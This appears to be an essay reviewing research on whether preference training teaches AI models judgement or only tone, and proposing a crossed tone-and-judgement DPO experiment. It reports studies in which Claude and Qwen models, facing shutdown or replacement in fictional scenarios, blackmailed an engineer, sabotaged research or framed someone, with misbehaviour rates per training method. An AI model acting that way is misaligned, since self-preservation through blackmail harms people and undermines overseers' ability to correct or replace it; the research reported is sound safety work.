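Judges can reward style over substance. Raghavendra and colleagues compared a Llama model trained on *LIMA*'s 1,000 chat examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The chat model solved 14.7% of school mathematics problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the chat model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. But on the questions that needed several steps, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

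In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to values. They tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional scenarios where a model acting on its own could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than later models that Anthropic had trained differently. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behavior depended partly on the character it was playing.

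These models had learned the right action in familiar settings but not the judgement to apply it in unfamiliar ones. This resembles the argument's conclusion, but the cause seems to be narrow training data, since these experiments don't show that tone interfered. Refusals are similarly fragile, as DPO on pairs of refusals can make a model comply more often.

Surface and judgement can also improve together. Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them. The model then did better on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating. If the effects of narrow training can spread this far, learning the manner of a value might also improve some of the judgement, although the researchers rewarded more than manner here.

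### Values from earlier training

Preference training may also matter less than the argument assumes. Bhatia and colleagues followed four Llama and Qwen models through SFT and then preference training, and classified their stances on 550 questions at each checkpoint. SFT changed the stances quickly. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, its probability of being neutral on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, it became more supportive of immigration. Both shifts matched the training data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat responses were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca responses were supportive.

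Preference training on ordinary datasets then changed stances much less. With DPO on UltraFeedback, no stance on abortion, immigration or climate change moved by more than 0.13. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift across methods as minimal, which seems too strong because SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, raised support on climate change by 0.27, about 70% of the largest SFT change above.

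Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* covers more than stances. It compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The released and SFT-only versions were very similar on most measures, including dilemmas, unsafe answers and cheating on a programming task. Google DeepMind warns that this may not hold for other models.

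Pretraining also affects how a model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its safety training didn't cover such scenarios, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. Training on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the training material included no examples of blackmail.

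If a model's judgement mostly comes from these earlier stages, DPO can improve its manner without much harming its judgement, but can't be relied on to repair poor judgement. Moving the effort to SFT is not a simple fix either. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly.

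### Manner as part of a value

The contrast between the two replies about the father also slightly understates the value of warmth. The blunt reply might offend the user, who could then ignore good advice. Amanda Askell, a lead author of the document that sets out Claude's values, told Axios that saying hard-to-hear things without harshness is "a way of exemplifying care for the person" (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026).

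Whether a response is honest can depend entirely on its wording. In an example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user asks about a medical trial that the model cited earlier but nobody can find. A good answer withdraws the claim plainly and says how strong the remaining evidence is. Caveats are honest when they match the evidence, but not when the model adds the same ones to every answer out of habit.

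This argument for warmth is mainly conceptual, and no experiment here measures how much a kind tone improves what people do with advice. It shows that developers shouldn't try to remove warmth, but it doesn't make the warm reply a good one. Adding sympathy improves the advice to break the promise, but the other reply still leaves the children in the car, however sympathetic it is.

### Training on reasons

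Developers can also try to teach judgement directly by explaining why some actions are better than others. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the document moves away from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model how to think.

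Kutasov and colleagues tested this idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with SFT. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Good actions in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Good actions with ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | About 3% |
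| The same kind of data, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The strongest evidence comes from the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Training on this data improved the model's own actions in quite different situations. If the model had learned only to sound thoughtful, we would not expect it to stop blackmailing people.

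The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ethical reasoning, though. To get responses with more of it, the researchers instructed the model that wrote them to be open, follow rules and respect human decisions, so those responses probably differed in other ways too. When they instead selected responses with a reward model from RLHF, the result was worse than the 15% from selecting good actions. The researchers think the reward model was a poor judge of behaviour in such settings, which lends some support to the worry about preference data.

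Li and colleagues got a similar result by training on explanations before SFT. In their tests, they put a model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. The table shows how often it then did something harmful.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither explanations nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents explaining the values, then examples | 5% | 7% |

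With many more examples, written reasoning alone nearly caught up on Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues also compared documents that explained the values behind five rules with documents of equal length that added more detailed rules. Both reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their rules to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the detailed rules.

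Reinforcement learning can also reward judgement directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote conversations with competing values or uncertain facts and scored each answer against criteria for that case. A model trained with these conversations as 5% of its data did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 other tests. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on three.

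All these methods give the model more information about judgement than a label for the better of two responses does. But most of the tests involve clear wrongs such as blackmail, so they provide less evidence about cases where two legitimate duties conflict and a thoughtful person might hesitate.

### Crossing tone with judgement

A direct test of the argument would use crossed pairs, with every dilemma answered in four ways:

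| | Well judged | Badly judged |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry. You can't keep this promise, because the children are in danger." | "I'm so sorry. His trust is precious, so keep the promise for now." |
| Blunt | "Break the promise. He could kill the children." | "Keep the promise. It's his business." |

Half the dilemmas should call for keeping a promise and half for breaking one, so that no stock phrase gives the answer. Researchers would use only dilemmas on which nearly everyone on a varied panel agrees, and would always label them according to the panel's decision.

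They would then train copies of one model with DPO on three datasets of equal size. In the first, both replies in a pair have the same tone. In the second, the well-judged reply is warmer in 80% of pairs and blunter in the rest. In the third, it is warmer in 99%. By the earlier formula, a model that has learned to prefer warmth still has 64% of its initial training signal in the second dataset but only 4% in the third. If saturation is the cause, judgement should improve a little more slowly in the second dataset than in the first, and much more slowly in the third.

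During training, the researchers would measure the margins on new pairs that differ only in tone, pairs that differ only in judgement, and pairs that contrast a warm reply that shows poor judgement with a blunt one that shows good judgement.

| Result | Meaning for the argument |
|---|---|
| Judgement improves with matched tones but stays poor in the other datasets, even with long training | Supports it |
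| Judgement improves after tone but reaches the same level as with matched tones | Supports "later" but not "less" |
| Judgement improves as fast as tone in all three datasets | Refutes the claim that judgement is harder to learn from pairs |
| Judgement stays poor even with matched tones | Tone isn't the obstacle, and the model may need reasons or better pretraining |

The model should also answer new dilemmas before and after training. An editor would rewrite its answers in a neutral tone, and the panel would score the decisions without knowing which version of the model made them. If the model ranks the pairs correctly but its own decisions don't improve, it has learned to recognize good judgement without using it.
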